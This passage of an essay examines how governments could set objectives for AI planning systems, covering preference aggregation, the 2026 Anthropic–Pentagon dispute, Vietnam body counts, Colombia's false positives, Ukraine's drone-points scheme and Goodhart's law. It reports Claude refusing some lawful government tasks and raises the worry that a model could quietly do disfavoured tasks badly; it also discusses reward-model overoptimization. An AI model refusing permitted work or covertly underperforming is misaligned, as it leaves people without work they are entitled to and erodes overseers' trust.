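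The Borda count also doesn't account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues gave the example of a college-advice chatbot whose mostly wealthy users prefer not to read about grants for poor students. Leaving the grants out spares the majority a small annoyance and does the minority much greater harm, but the learned scores favour leaving them out. They proved that no method can reliably recover average benefit from comparisons alone. They didn't conclude that strong preferences should always prevail, since catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too. In a ministry, that could mean following one very hawkish official.

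Raters who understand the system can also gain by lying. If two of the three officials who favour escorts falsely rank the strike last, the totals become 6 for escorts, 5 for the strike and 4 for negotiation, so escorts win. Officials who know that their ratings will shape a military planning system would have strong reason to lie in this way, though hired raters who judge chatbot answers may not bother.

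As a partial remedy, the authors trained models that output a range of scores for each option instead of a single number. They tested this on a public set of ratings in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the model had no information about which standard each rater had used. In one version, the features available to the model explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness ratings alone, 77 per cent for harmlessness alone and only 53 per cent for the mixture. So the method can detect that raters are applying different standards. This could be useful to a government, because the AI could flag the options on which officials disagree and refer them to a minister.

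But the minister can't use it to determine who is right. The paper also tests a more cautious method, which scores each option near the bottom of its range. This accounts for disagreement among raters rather than the danger of war, and with the five officials it would probably still select the strike, since none of them ranked it last.

### Letting the authorised office decide

A government could tell the AI that the national interest is whatever the authorised office decides, instead of combining views. In Arrow's terms, one person's ranking would then prevail, but voters in a democracy can remove that person.

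Australia does this openly in one area. Its Foreign Acquisitions and Takeovers Act 1975 lets the Treasurer, the country's finance minister, block a foreign purchase that he or she considers contrary to the national interest. Parliament left the phrase undefined. The government publishes factors it usually considers, such as national security, competition and the character of the investor, and the Treasurer judges each case. In 2013 the Treasurer, Joe Hockey, rejected an American company's bid for GrainCorp, a large grain handler. One of his reasons was that approving such an unpopular deal could weaken public support for foreign investment, a concern that an AI working from the published factors could easily have missed.

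This procedure works because a person with authority looks at each case. An AI agent that makes hundreds of small choices a night can't ask the Treasurer about each one. It has to guess what the office would decide, and for that it needs some idea of what the office is trying to achieve. The rule also provides no way to judge that the office got it wrong, a weakness it shares with Krasner's method.

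In *The National Interest and Its Interpretation* (1999), the political scientist Miroslav Nincic argued that judging whether a policy serves the national interest depends on how democratic the decision was. By that standard, a strike that parliament openly debated and approved has a better claim to serving the national interest than the same strike ordered in secret. It is much easier to check who approved a plan and what they knew than whether the plan was good for the country.

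But a democratic decision can be a bad one. In August 1964, with only two votes against, Congress authorised President Johnson to use force in Vietnam after reports of two attacks on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. The second attack almost certainly never happened. A supporter of Nincic could reply that a decision based on false information was less democratic than it looked. That's fair, but it means an AI that supplies the information affects how democratic the decision is.

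Another question is which office has authority. A legislature, a court and a defence minister may each have the final say over part of the same operation, and the company that trained the model may have added its own instructions.

### Where developers put the government

OpenAI's specification for its models, the Model Spec, sets out a chain of command in which the company's own rules come first, then instructions from businesses that build on the model, then those from users. Anthropic's equivalent is its constitution for Claude, which runs to more than 20,000 words and which the company uses in training and for transparency, according to Lawfare. The constitution generally gives most trust to Anthropic, less to businesses that deploy the model and less still to users, and it includes a few things that Claude should refuse no matter who asks.

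Neither company gave governments a special place. A defence ministry that buys the standard product would be a customer whose instructions rank below the developer's. This ranking makes sense for a company that sells one model to millions of people and doesn't want customers to switch off its safeguards. But the procedural answer puts the authorised office at the top. Anthropic has said that some of its specialised models don't fully fit its constitution, so a government version could follow a different order. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon publicly disputed that order.

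### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". It gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

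In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger troops and civilians, and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. A developer is well placed to know what its models can do, and tests could eventually settle whether they are reliable enough for weapons, but the objection to surveillance is about what a state should do. Anthropic also told the Pentagon that existing law wasn't written for what AI makes possible, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough.

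The Pentagon objected mostly to who would set the limit. According to Security Management, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department didn't want to use AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to lift its restrictions. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, shutting it out of defence work, or declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

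Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label. He demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), denied this in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, writing that operational decisions belong to the military and that the two exceptions covered broad areas of use, not individual operations.

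The line between the two is less clear than he suggested. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, recalled that Anthropic's leaders offered to make exceptions to one of the limits if the department called them in real time. The company may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander who had to phone a supplier during an operation would probably see it as a veto.

Michael also objected to the values built into the model. In a television interview in March, he said the country couldn't have a company with "a different policy preference that is baked into the model through its constitution", quoted in Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*. He warned that soldiers could end up with ineffective weapons and body armour, according to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*.

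This worry is reasonable in principle, because a model whose training disfavored some lawful task might do it badly without anyone noticing, whereas an explicit refusal would be visible. But there is little evidence that Claude did this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically, see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the department and its cloud providers tested each new model before deploying it. The known refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them.

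The federal appeals court in Washington gave built-in restrictions more weight. Its judges noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic had written that, to the best of its knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected any government mission. Both statements can be true, because a model can refuse a task for reasons unrelated to weapons or surveillance.

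OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said it had kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons through existing law, the contract and safeguards it would run itself. Amodei called those safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo, and later apologised for the memo's tone. If the safeguards work, the Pentagon accepted limits built into one company's system while fighting another company over limits in a contract. The difference may be that OpenAI let the law define what was allowed. That gives the government more control, because its lawyers are the first to interpret the law and Congress can change it.

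The courts have split as well. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws to exclude it. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, although the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, objected that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

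On 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other exclusion. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over the company's opinions, and that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". This reasoning is close to the procedural answer. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at hostile states, not at a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

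On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely. The Pentagon had already moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by September.

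Whatever the courts decide, the developer and the state will each continue to set part of the system's objective, and neither can see all of it. The Pentagon can test how Claude behaves but can't identify everything that training put into it, and Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do. If the government changes suppliers, a different developer will set Anthropic's part. Constantin reported that a presidential memo in June required vendors to get approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on, but this protects the government only from changes made after delivery.

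Nincic's standard doesn't clearly favour either side. Hegseth imposed the "any lawful use" rule by memorandum, and Anthropic set its limits as company policy. Hegseth does answer to an elected president, unlike AI company executives. But a limit on surveilling citizens protects the people who are supposed to hold that president to account.

Most governments have even less say, because they rely on models from abroad. When the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June, Indian developers lost access overnight, according to Constantin. A country that plans its foreign policy with an imported model has to consider the preferences of the developer and the developer's government as well as its own.

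## What happened when governments turned war aims into numbers?

Whoever has the authority to set an objective usually then looks for something to count. Governments did this with their armies decades before they had AI. An army that promotes officers for a high score is an optimizer, because thousands of people look for ways to raise the number and those who find them get the better commands.

### Why the Americans in Vietnam counted the dead

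In most wars, commanders can follow their progress on a map, but in South Vietnam, American troops could clear a valley and find the enemy back in it a month later. They also couldn't capture the enemy's capital, because Washington had ruled out invading North Vietnam for fear of a war with China. The political aim was to preserve a non-communist South Vietnam. General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces there from 1964 to 1968, hoped to achieve this largely by attrition, destroying enemy units faster than the communists could replace them.

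The arithmetic is simple. If the enemy has S soldiers, gains R new ones in a month and loses L, then at the end of the month it has

S + R − L

American officials in the Vietnam War called the point at which the enemy began losing soldiers faster than it could replace them the crossover point. Small Wars Journal's *The On-Going Battle for the Soul of the Army* describes it as one of Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's measures of success. American troops could do little to reduce the number of recruits, who came from North Vietnam and from villages all over the South, but they could do a great deal to increase enemy losses. Those losses were mostly deaths, so the body count became the natural measure.

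In April 1967, Westmoreland told President Johnson that his forces appeared to have reached the crossover point everywhere except the two northernmost provinces. Nine months later, communist forces attacked more than a hundred towns and cities in the Tet offensive.

Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, argued that Westmoreland's figure for L, enemy losses, was roughly right but that he misjudged the rest of the equation. The Americans vastly underestimated how many dead North Vietnam would accept. They also underestimated how far it could control its losses, since its units could avoid battle or withdraw across the border to recover when losses rose too high. The plan treated L as something the Americans determined, although Hanoi partly determined it too.

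The formula also has no term for the South Vietnamese government. The enemy's army could have shrunk for years without villagers coming to trust the authorities in Saigon any more than before.

### How soldiers produced the count

After a fight, a platoon leader often looked over the ground, or guessed from a distance, and radioed a body count to his company. Each headquarters added up the numbers it received and passed on the total. According to Askonas, small infantry patrols were the most likely to exaggerate. Artillery and bombing caused the largest share of the deaths, and officers estimated those more cautiously.

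The officers who reported these numbers also depended on them for promotion. They usually held a field command for six or twelve months, which was far too short to rebuild a district or win support for its government, so the body count was the one measure they could reliably improve before their superiors assessed them. An internal Army review in 1970, quoted by the journalist Nick Turse in Type Investigations (2008), considered what would happen if commanders also tied rest periods, leave and medals to the count. It concluded that the pressure to kill indiscriminately, or at least to report every Vietnamese casualty as an enemy, would seem "practically irresistible".

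Douglas Kinnard, an American general, overheard a colonel tell a senior general that the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in South Vietnam, were getting harder to find. "Well, brigade commanders aren't," the general replied, according to *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013). Junior officers in a 1970 Army study described receiving quotas and orders to go out and recount until they had enough bodies. Their most common response was "Nobody out there believes the body count," as quoted in Wikipedia's *Vietnam War body count controversy*.

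Some commanders resisted the emphasis on body counts. HistoryNet reports that General Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division, said he didn't know his division's count and "didn't care a hell of a lot". The pressure on soldiers therefore depended a good deal on who commanded them. Askonas thought the count was a straightforward case of Goodhart's law and would have remained a valuable measure if headquarters could have collected it in total secrecy.

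### Operation Speedy Express

Few commanders pushed for a high body count as hard as Major General Julian Ewell. His Ninth Infantry Division ran Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta, a farming region of nearly six million people, from December 1968 through May 1969. Ewell had learned about operations research, the use of mathematics to improve military operations, in an earlier post, according to the *Vietnam Studies* volume he later wrote with his deputy, Ira Hunt.

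The operation was very successful by the measure he cared about. The division claimed 10,899 enemy dead and lost 267 Americans. In March 1969 it reported seventy-six enemy dead for every American, when the usual American ratio was ten to one. But over the whole operation it captured only 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen people it said it had killed.

Army officials said troops couldn't easily recover the missing weapons because the ground was swampy and many of the engagements took place at night or involved aircraft, according to Vietnam War Commemoration's *Operation SPEEDY EXPRESS Begins*. Turse collected a good deal of evidence for a worse explanation, that many of the dead had never carried a weapon.

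One source, an anonymous sergeant in the division, wrote to senior generals in 1970 and 1971 describing a policy of shooting anyone who ran. He said helicopters would hover over a man in a field until he got scared, then open fire. The sergeant knew of no direct order to shoot civilians, but he thought the results were the same as if there had been one.

The division had rules against this kind of killing. The sergeant described an artillery observer who said he couldn't fire on a village because his map marked it as populated. The battalion commander got angry and declared that the company was in contact with the enemy, which allowed the observer to fire. The sergeant, who was there, wrote that the company wasn't in contact with anyone. The rule had an exception for contact with the enemy, and an officer who wanted a high count decided when it applied.

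Captured weapons were harder to fake than body counts because troops had to hand in any weapons they reported. The sergeant's unit claimed that the weapons had fallen into canals or paddies, even in the dry season, when many were empty. Another officer, Major Edwin Deagle, analysed the division's figures and found that one of its ten infantry battalions had captured 40 per cent of the division's total. Swamps and darkness don't easily explain such a large gap within one division, although the battalions didn't all face the same enemy.

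Nobody knows how many civilians died. An American official told *Newsweek*'s Saigon bureau chief, Kevin Buckley, that as many as 5,000 had. In 1972 the Army's inspector general reported in secret that he could not establish an exact figure, but that the evidence suggested between 5,000 and 7,000 civilian casualties, a term that may include the wounded. If all of them died and the division counted every one as an enemy, civilians would make up between 46 and 64 per cent of its total.

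Ewell and Hunt rejected the charge. They wrote in 1974 that they had not been obsessed with the body count and that their methods had ended up "unbrutalizing" the war. In 2006 Hunt said he found it unbelievable that people would shoot civilians just to increase a count. Several officers who served under them, including a battalion commander and the general in charge of the division's artillery, contradicted them.

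The Army promoted Ewell in April 1969 and gave him a larger command. The operation's damage to pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under Saigon's control, didn't reduce his score. Askonas adds that the officials in charge of pacification were furious because the operation had undone years of their work.

### What the generals and the historians concluded

War Room, the Army War College's online journal, reports that after Kinnard retired, he sent a sixty-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. About two-thirds of them completed it, according to the World of Books description of his book.

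According to the historian Lewis Sorley, 61 per cent of the generals said the body count was "often inflated". Kinnard later gave the same percentage for "grossly exaggerated", a much stronger claim. Sorley's version is probably closer to the questionnaire, so the figure is better evidence that inflation was common than that it was huge. The count was supposed to measure the success of search-and-destroy, the tactic of hunting enemy units. The generals were split on that tactic, with 38 per cent calling it sound, 26 per cent saying it had been sound at first and 32 per cent saying it was not sound.

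Almost 70 per cent of the generals had been uncertain of the war's objectives, according to History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*. That answer did them less credit than blaming a statistic, which they might have preferred to do when looking back on a war that had gone badly. A general who doesn't know what the war is for can't notice when the count stops measuring progress towards that goal.

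The 61 per cent seems to conflict with Askonas, who judged from later evidence on North Vietnamese losses that the American totals were off by no more than fifteen or twenty per cent. They could both be right, because patrols inflated their reports but many communist soldiers also died where nobody could count them, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. If a patrol counts a dead farmer as a guerrilla and misses a dead guerrilla in the forest, the total is correct even though it includes a civilian.

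Historians have also questioned how much the body count mattered to senior commanders and officials. Daddis (2009), in *A Problem of Metrics*, disputed the common view that it was the Army's main indicator of success, since the command in Saigon and the Pentagon produced vast numbers of reports on other things. Askonas, who relies heavily on Daddis, puts the number of measures at more than 180. They included enemy activity, the training of South Vietnamese troops and popular opinion, and IBM mainframes in Saigon processed them day and night. Daddis's dissertation, *No Sure Victory*, describes how staff officers struggled to identify which measures were useful.

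This is the problem of weights that the ministry faced in the strait. With 180 measures, some will improve in any given month while others get worse, and only a clear strategy can show which matter more. The command had no strategy that could rank them, so headquarters couldn't draw a conclusion from all the measures it collected. Battalion commanders could choose without such a strategy, and they pursued the number they knew could get them promoted. So the two accounts of Vietnam fit together fairly well.

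Askonas argued that pushing the good numbers up and the bad numbers down, which is how people use metrics, is itself the logic of attrition, even when the numbers concern roads and elections. If he is right, adding more humane measures would not have saved the American effort. That may be too strong, since rewarding officers for fewer civilian deaths would at least have changed what they did at night in the Delta. But he is right that improving many indicators doesn't amount to a strategy.

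### Scoring hamlets by computer

The most ambitious of the other measures was the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the Americans introduced in 1967 to track the South Vietnamese government's control of the countryside. American advisers reported every month on more than 10,000 hamlets, the small settlements that make up a village. At first they graded each hamlet themselves, from A to E, on eighteen indicators. An adviser who wanted to show progress could easily turn a C into a B. In a later version, advisers answered more specific questions and a computer assigned the grades.

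The computer combined the answers to 169 questions about security, politics and the economy into one security score from 1 (very insecure) to 5 (very secure). It used a Bayesian method, which starts with a probability for each level of security and revises these probabilities with every answer. In a simplified example with one question and invented figures, the adviser answers yes to "Did guerrillas enter the hamlet at night?"

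| Security level | Probability before the answer | Chance of a "yes" at this level | Probability after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very insecure) | 20% | 70% | 35% |
| 2 | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| 3 | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 5 (very secure) | 20% | 10% | 5% |

The computer gets the last column by multiplying the two middle columns and scaling the results to add up to 100 per cent. The average level, weighted by these probabilities, fell from 3 to 2.2 after the answer. Another 168 answers would move it up or down.

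The method is sound, but the chances in the third column had to come from judgement because nobody had a list of hamlets whose true security they already knew. The result looked much more objective than the old letter grades, but it still depended on what its designers thought a secure hamlet was like.

The computer then rounded each score to the nearest whole number. Because computing power was limited, nobody saved or printed the unrounded scores, so Air Force planners saw only the rounded ones when deciding where to bomb, according to a summary in Naked Capitalism's *More Bombs, More Shells, More Napalm* (2016). A hamlet scoring 2.49 appeared to planners as a 2, and one scoring 2.51 as a 3. Hamlets just below a rounding cutoff were substantially more likely to be hit than those just above it.

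Decades later, the economists Dell and Querubin (2018) used this accident to estimate the effects of the bombing in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*. Such estimates are ordinarily very difficult because the Air Force bombed places where the insurgents were already strong, and those places may have stayed insecure whether or not they were bombed. Dell and Querubin reconstructed the unrounded scores and compared hamlets just below a rounding threshold with hamlets just above it. The two groups should have been nearly identical beforehand, so if they later diverged, the extra bombing was the likely cause.

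"Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention" found that US bombing in South Vietnam backfired. The bombing increased the military and political activity of the communist insurgency, weakened local government and made people less active in noncommunist civic life.

They also compared places on either side of a boundary between two military regions where American forces used different strategies. The strategy that emphasised overwhelming firepower "plausibly increased insurgent attacks" and worsened attitudes towards the Americans. This comparison is weaker because neighbouring regions can differ in other ways.

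The main result applies only to hamlets near the thresholds, which may have been easier to push towards the insurgents than hamlets deep in insurgent territory. It also depends on the assumption that rounding affected hamlets only through bombing, and it doesn't cover air strikes on supply routes or on North Vietnam. In a research brief, Dell and Querubin noted that they couldn't compare any of these strategies with staying out of the war.

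Unlike Ewell's failure, this one required no cheating. The score may have described fairly well which hamlets were insecure, but it didn't measure whether bombing would make them safer. Planners assumed it would, and they were wrong. If the insurgents grew stronger in a bombed hamlet, its score would fall the next month, making another strike more likely. Better questions or a faster computer would have identified the insecure hamlets more accurately, but planners would still have bombed them.

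### Colombia's "false positives"

One obvious repair for the body count is to demand a weapon with each body. Colombia shows how soldiers can get round that too.

When President Álvaro Uribe took office in 2002, the Colombian army was fighting left-wing guerrillas, chiefly the FARC, and he promised to defeat them. Commanders pressed their units for kills and rewarded them with leave, medals and promotions. A 2005 defence ministry directive set out payments for guerrillas captured or killed. Some soldiers met the demand by murdering civilians. In the best-known cases, recruiters promised work to poor young men from Soacha, a town next to Bogotá, and took them to the other end of the country. Soldiers shot them, dressed the bodies in combat clothing, put guns beside them and reported them as guerrillas killed in action.

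Colombians call these victims "false positives". In 2021, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, the tribunal that Colombia created under its 2016 peace agreement, put their number at 6,402 or more between 2002 and 2008. The Colombian soldiers planted weapons on the bodies, which hid the kind of evidence that had exposed the killings in the Mekong Delta, where troops recovered few weapons for the number of dead they reported.

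*The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) tested whether rewards for kills led to the false positives. Both colonels and generals commanded brigades, but colonels still had their most important promotion ahead of them, so the rewards should have influenced them more. During the period of strong incentives, there were significantly more false positives in municipalities where colonels commanded a higher share of the brigades. There were also more where the courts were weaker.

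The study may have missed some differences between places under colonels and places under generals, but a permanent difference wouldn't explain why the gap appeared when the incentives began. In an earlier version of the study, Acemoglu and colleagues also found that local courts got worse during this period in municipalities with more colonels, while security showed no discernible improvement. The decline of the courts is especially worrying for anyone who relies on an outside check, because strong courts limited the killing, but strong incentives seem to have weakened the courts.

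### Ukraine's points for drone strikes

Ukraine is running the largest current experiment in rewarding soldiers for results, and its officials have clearly thought about cheating. Under the Army of Drones Bonus programme, units earn points for each Russian soldier they kill or seriously wound and for each vehicle or weapon they destroy. They exchange the points for drones, ground robots and electronic warfare equipment in an online shop called the Brave1 Market. "The more you destroy, the more you receive," Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of the agency that devised the scheme, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026).

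Ukrainian military units ordered $1 billion worth of equipment in the market's first year (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*). More than 400 units received around 500,000 drones and other systems. The defence ministry also publishes rankings of units by points.

Most point values are classified, but in 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, who has since become defence minister, said killing an infantryman was worth 12 points. By November 2026 the National Guard had collected more than 1.7 million points, worth $195 million, according to the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform (2026). That comes to about $115 a point, so killing an infantryman would earn a unit roughly $1,400 in equipment. Officials have said that a unit gets about ten times as much for capturing a soldier, because Ukraine can exchange him for a Ukrainian prisoner.

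### Changing the weights

Officials change these values often. According to Hrytseniuk, Russia responded to drone attacks by pulling its equipment back from the front and sending small groups of infantry forward. In September 2025, Ukraine doubled the points for hitting soldiers. In March 2026 it added a bonus for new ways of using unmanned systems, and in April it made a Russian drone operator worth twice as much as an infantryman. On 4 December it announced that short-range air defence units would earn five times as much for a jet-powered attack drone as for an ordinary propeller-driven one. Encompass' *A Brave1 for NATO* (2026), which argues that NATO should adopt a similar system, describes values that change weekly.

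Ukraine's system improves on the American one in Vietnam because Ukraine can change what it rewards when Russia changes its tactics. The American command kept counting bodies while the enemy decided when to fight. Ukraine's system also divides the work sensibly, since the ministry decides which threats matter most and commanders choose the equipment that suits their crews. If the ministry weights a threat wrongly, the error might last for weeks instead of years, provided somebody notices it.

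### What the videos prove

Verification is much stricter than it was in Vietnam. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) describes how Ukrainian troops upload footage of each strike to DELTA, the military's battlefield software, and specialists at Brave1 check it. Each claim needs at least two videos, typically one from the attacking drone and one from another drone watching it. This would make it hard for a unit to invent a strike or count the same bodies repeatedly to meet a quota.

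Video is weaker evidence of what a strike achieved. Ukraine recorded about 105,800 drone hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October, but Averre points out that a hit means only that the drone reached its target, not that it destroyed it. The rise could reflect more drones, better crews or additions to the target list. Even perfect footage of a burning truck doesn't show whether hitting a different target would have mattered more.

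Early on, in 2025, some soldiers complained to the BBC that units wasted time trying to claim each other's hits and sometimes attacked vehicles already out of action to earn more points. Video checks can miss both habits because the strikes really happened. The rewards could also widen the gap between units, since a unit in a busy sector can earn drones that help it earn more drones, while a unit on a quiet stretch of front can't. The ordinary supply system continues alongside the market, which should limit the damage.

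Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces want enemy personnel to make up at least 30 per cent of everything they hit, and had reached 29.59 per cent over eleven months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's drone strategy leaves Russia losing more troops than it can replace* (2026). A commander under pressure to raise that share can do so by hitting more soldiers or by passing up strikes on equipment such as trucks.

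### The crossover point again

Fedorov has described a wider aim similar to Westmoreland's. In the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 35,200 enemy personnel losses in April* (2026), he said a key objective was for Russia to lose more soldiers "than it can replace". In January, President Volodymyr Zelensky set the "optimal level" of Russian losses at about 50,000 a month. The ministry counted 35,203 in April, all with video evidence.

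According to UNITED24, a Ukrainian state outlet, drones killed or seriously wounded 156,735 Russian personnel from December 2025 to April 2026, while Russia recruited 148,400. The difference of only 8,335 would disappear if about one in nineteen of those casualties recovered and returned to the front. In a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, a Finnish military analysis organisation, pointed out that the Ukrainian figures don't separate the dead from the wounded and that some of the wounded may return. However, the figures cover only drones, so Russia's total losses were higher.

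Analysts disagree less about the size of Russia's losses than about how they will affect the war. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that Russia can't build up reserves at this rate of loss, which has forced the Kremlin to postpone expanding its forces. But he said that "just killing Russian infantry" won't win the war, because most of the fighting is now between the two sides' drone units. Franz-Stefan Gady, who works with CNAS, thought it reasonable to assume that Russia was losing more men than it recruited, but said it would not run out of manpower.

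Ukraine is defending its own territory against a regular army that wears uniforms, so its count is much closer to what the country needs than the American count was in Vietnam. But it has the same weakness as the old formula, because R depends on how much the Kremlin will pay recruits and whether it dares to conscript more people. Drone crews can't score points for changing either of these.

The footage may also shape future AI systems. Averre reports that Ukraine uses its records to help AI systems learn what works and now offers those records to allies. A system trained to find high-scoring strikes would learn both the tactics and the ministry's scoring weights, including any that officials later decided were wrong.

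### Guns that shot down almost nothing

Early in the Second World War, German and Italian aircraft were sinking British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. The British put anti-aircraft guns on some of the ships, but guns were scarce, the crews had little training, and people argued for nearly a year about whether to continue. Analysts finally examined the records and found that the gunners had shot down the attacker in only about 4 per cent of attacks, which seemed too few to justify such an expensive weapon.

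The analysts then realised that they were measuring the wrong thing. The guns were there to protect the ships, so they compared ships that had fired at their attackers with ships that had not. *OR in the Atlantic* (Naval Gazing, 2018) reports that firing cut the chance of being sunk in level bombing attacks from 25 per cent to 10 per cent. A pilot under fire tends to stay further away or aim badly. In a hundred such attacks, the guns would bring down perhaps four aircraft but save about fifteen ships, so the merchant ships kept their guns.

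Analysts used similar reasoning to show that large convoys were clearly better than small ones, because they lost a smaller share of their ships. Large convoys had looked useless when judged by the number of ships sunk per attack, which was about the same whether the convoy was large or small. But losing three ships out of sixty is much better than losing three out of thirty, and a large convoy was hardly easier to find.

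The analysts could also use the measure to reject equipment. Nets hung from booms to catch torpedoes worked, and ships that used them under attack had saved the equivalent of about three and a half ships with their cargoes. But the navy had fitted nets to 590 ships, at roughly twice the cost of what the nets had saved, so the analysts recommended that it stop fitting them.

These studies had several advantages over the body count. Everyone agreed that the ships should arrive. The result was visible within hours, and a captain could not easily report a sunken ship as safe. The analysts used the figures to decide about equipment, and no gunner's promotion depended on them. They could also compare ships that fired with ships that didn't, whereas Ewell's staff never compared districts with and without his helicopters.

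Their measure was nearly the same as the thirty-day count of safe passages in the strait. That count would be a good way to decide which guns to fit to a tanker, but not to choose between escorting the tanker and bombing a neighbour's coast, because most of the consequences that matter fall on people who aren't on the ship.

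## Why does a measure stop tracking its goal once it is pursued?

British analysts' count of surviving ships stayed useful when they acted on it, but the American body count lost much of its meaning when commanders acted on it. Goodhart's law describes what happened to the body count without explaining why the ship count was different. Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them. They can collapse for different reasons, and a fix for one may do nothing for another. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: selection on noise, extreme values, broken causal links and adversaries.

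### Choosing the luckiest plan

Every measure contains some error, so the highest-scoring option is usually one whose error happened to raise its score. Manheim and Garrabrant thought no inexact measure could avoid this.

Suppose a planning staff writes 100 plans for the strait and a simulator scores each one. The plans' true values follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 1. The simulator's errors follow the same curve and are independent of the plans' values. Each score is the plan's value plus the error, so scores vary more than values do, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan scores about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5.

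To find out how much of that score is real, multiply it by

variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

where variance is the standard deviation squared. Both variances are 1 here, so half the score is real and the winning plan is worth about 1.8 on average. Nobody cheated, and the simulator was right on average across the hundred plans. A minister who expects 3.5 will usually be disappointed anyway.

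Going by the score was still sensible, since a random plan is worth zero on average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that if this were the only mechanism, true value would always rise with the score. The middle columns below show this rise. The last column adds a simulator fault that gives one plan in 1,000 an undeserved 50 points.

| Plans searched | Winner's score | Winner's true worth | True worth with the rare fault |
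|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

If the staff search 100 plans, they will seldom find one that triggers the fault. If they search 1,000, they probably will, and a plan that triggers it wins regardless of merit, so searching ten times as many plans leads to a worse choice. If they search 10,000, about ten plans will trigger the fault, and the staff will in effect be choosing only among those ten.

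Errors have a heavy tail when huge ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that over-optimizing a measure can be merely useless or actively harmful, depending on how heavy-tailed the gap between measure and goal is. The proof assumes that the gap is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and also describes a benign case, in which the measure stops correlating with the goal among the top scorers but the goal keeps improving.

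Ordinary testing is bad at finding heavy tails. Staff who checked 50 typical plans by hand would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding the simulator's fault.

### Sixty warships, cheap insurance and a rival who can count

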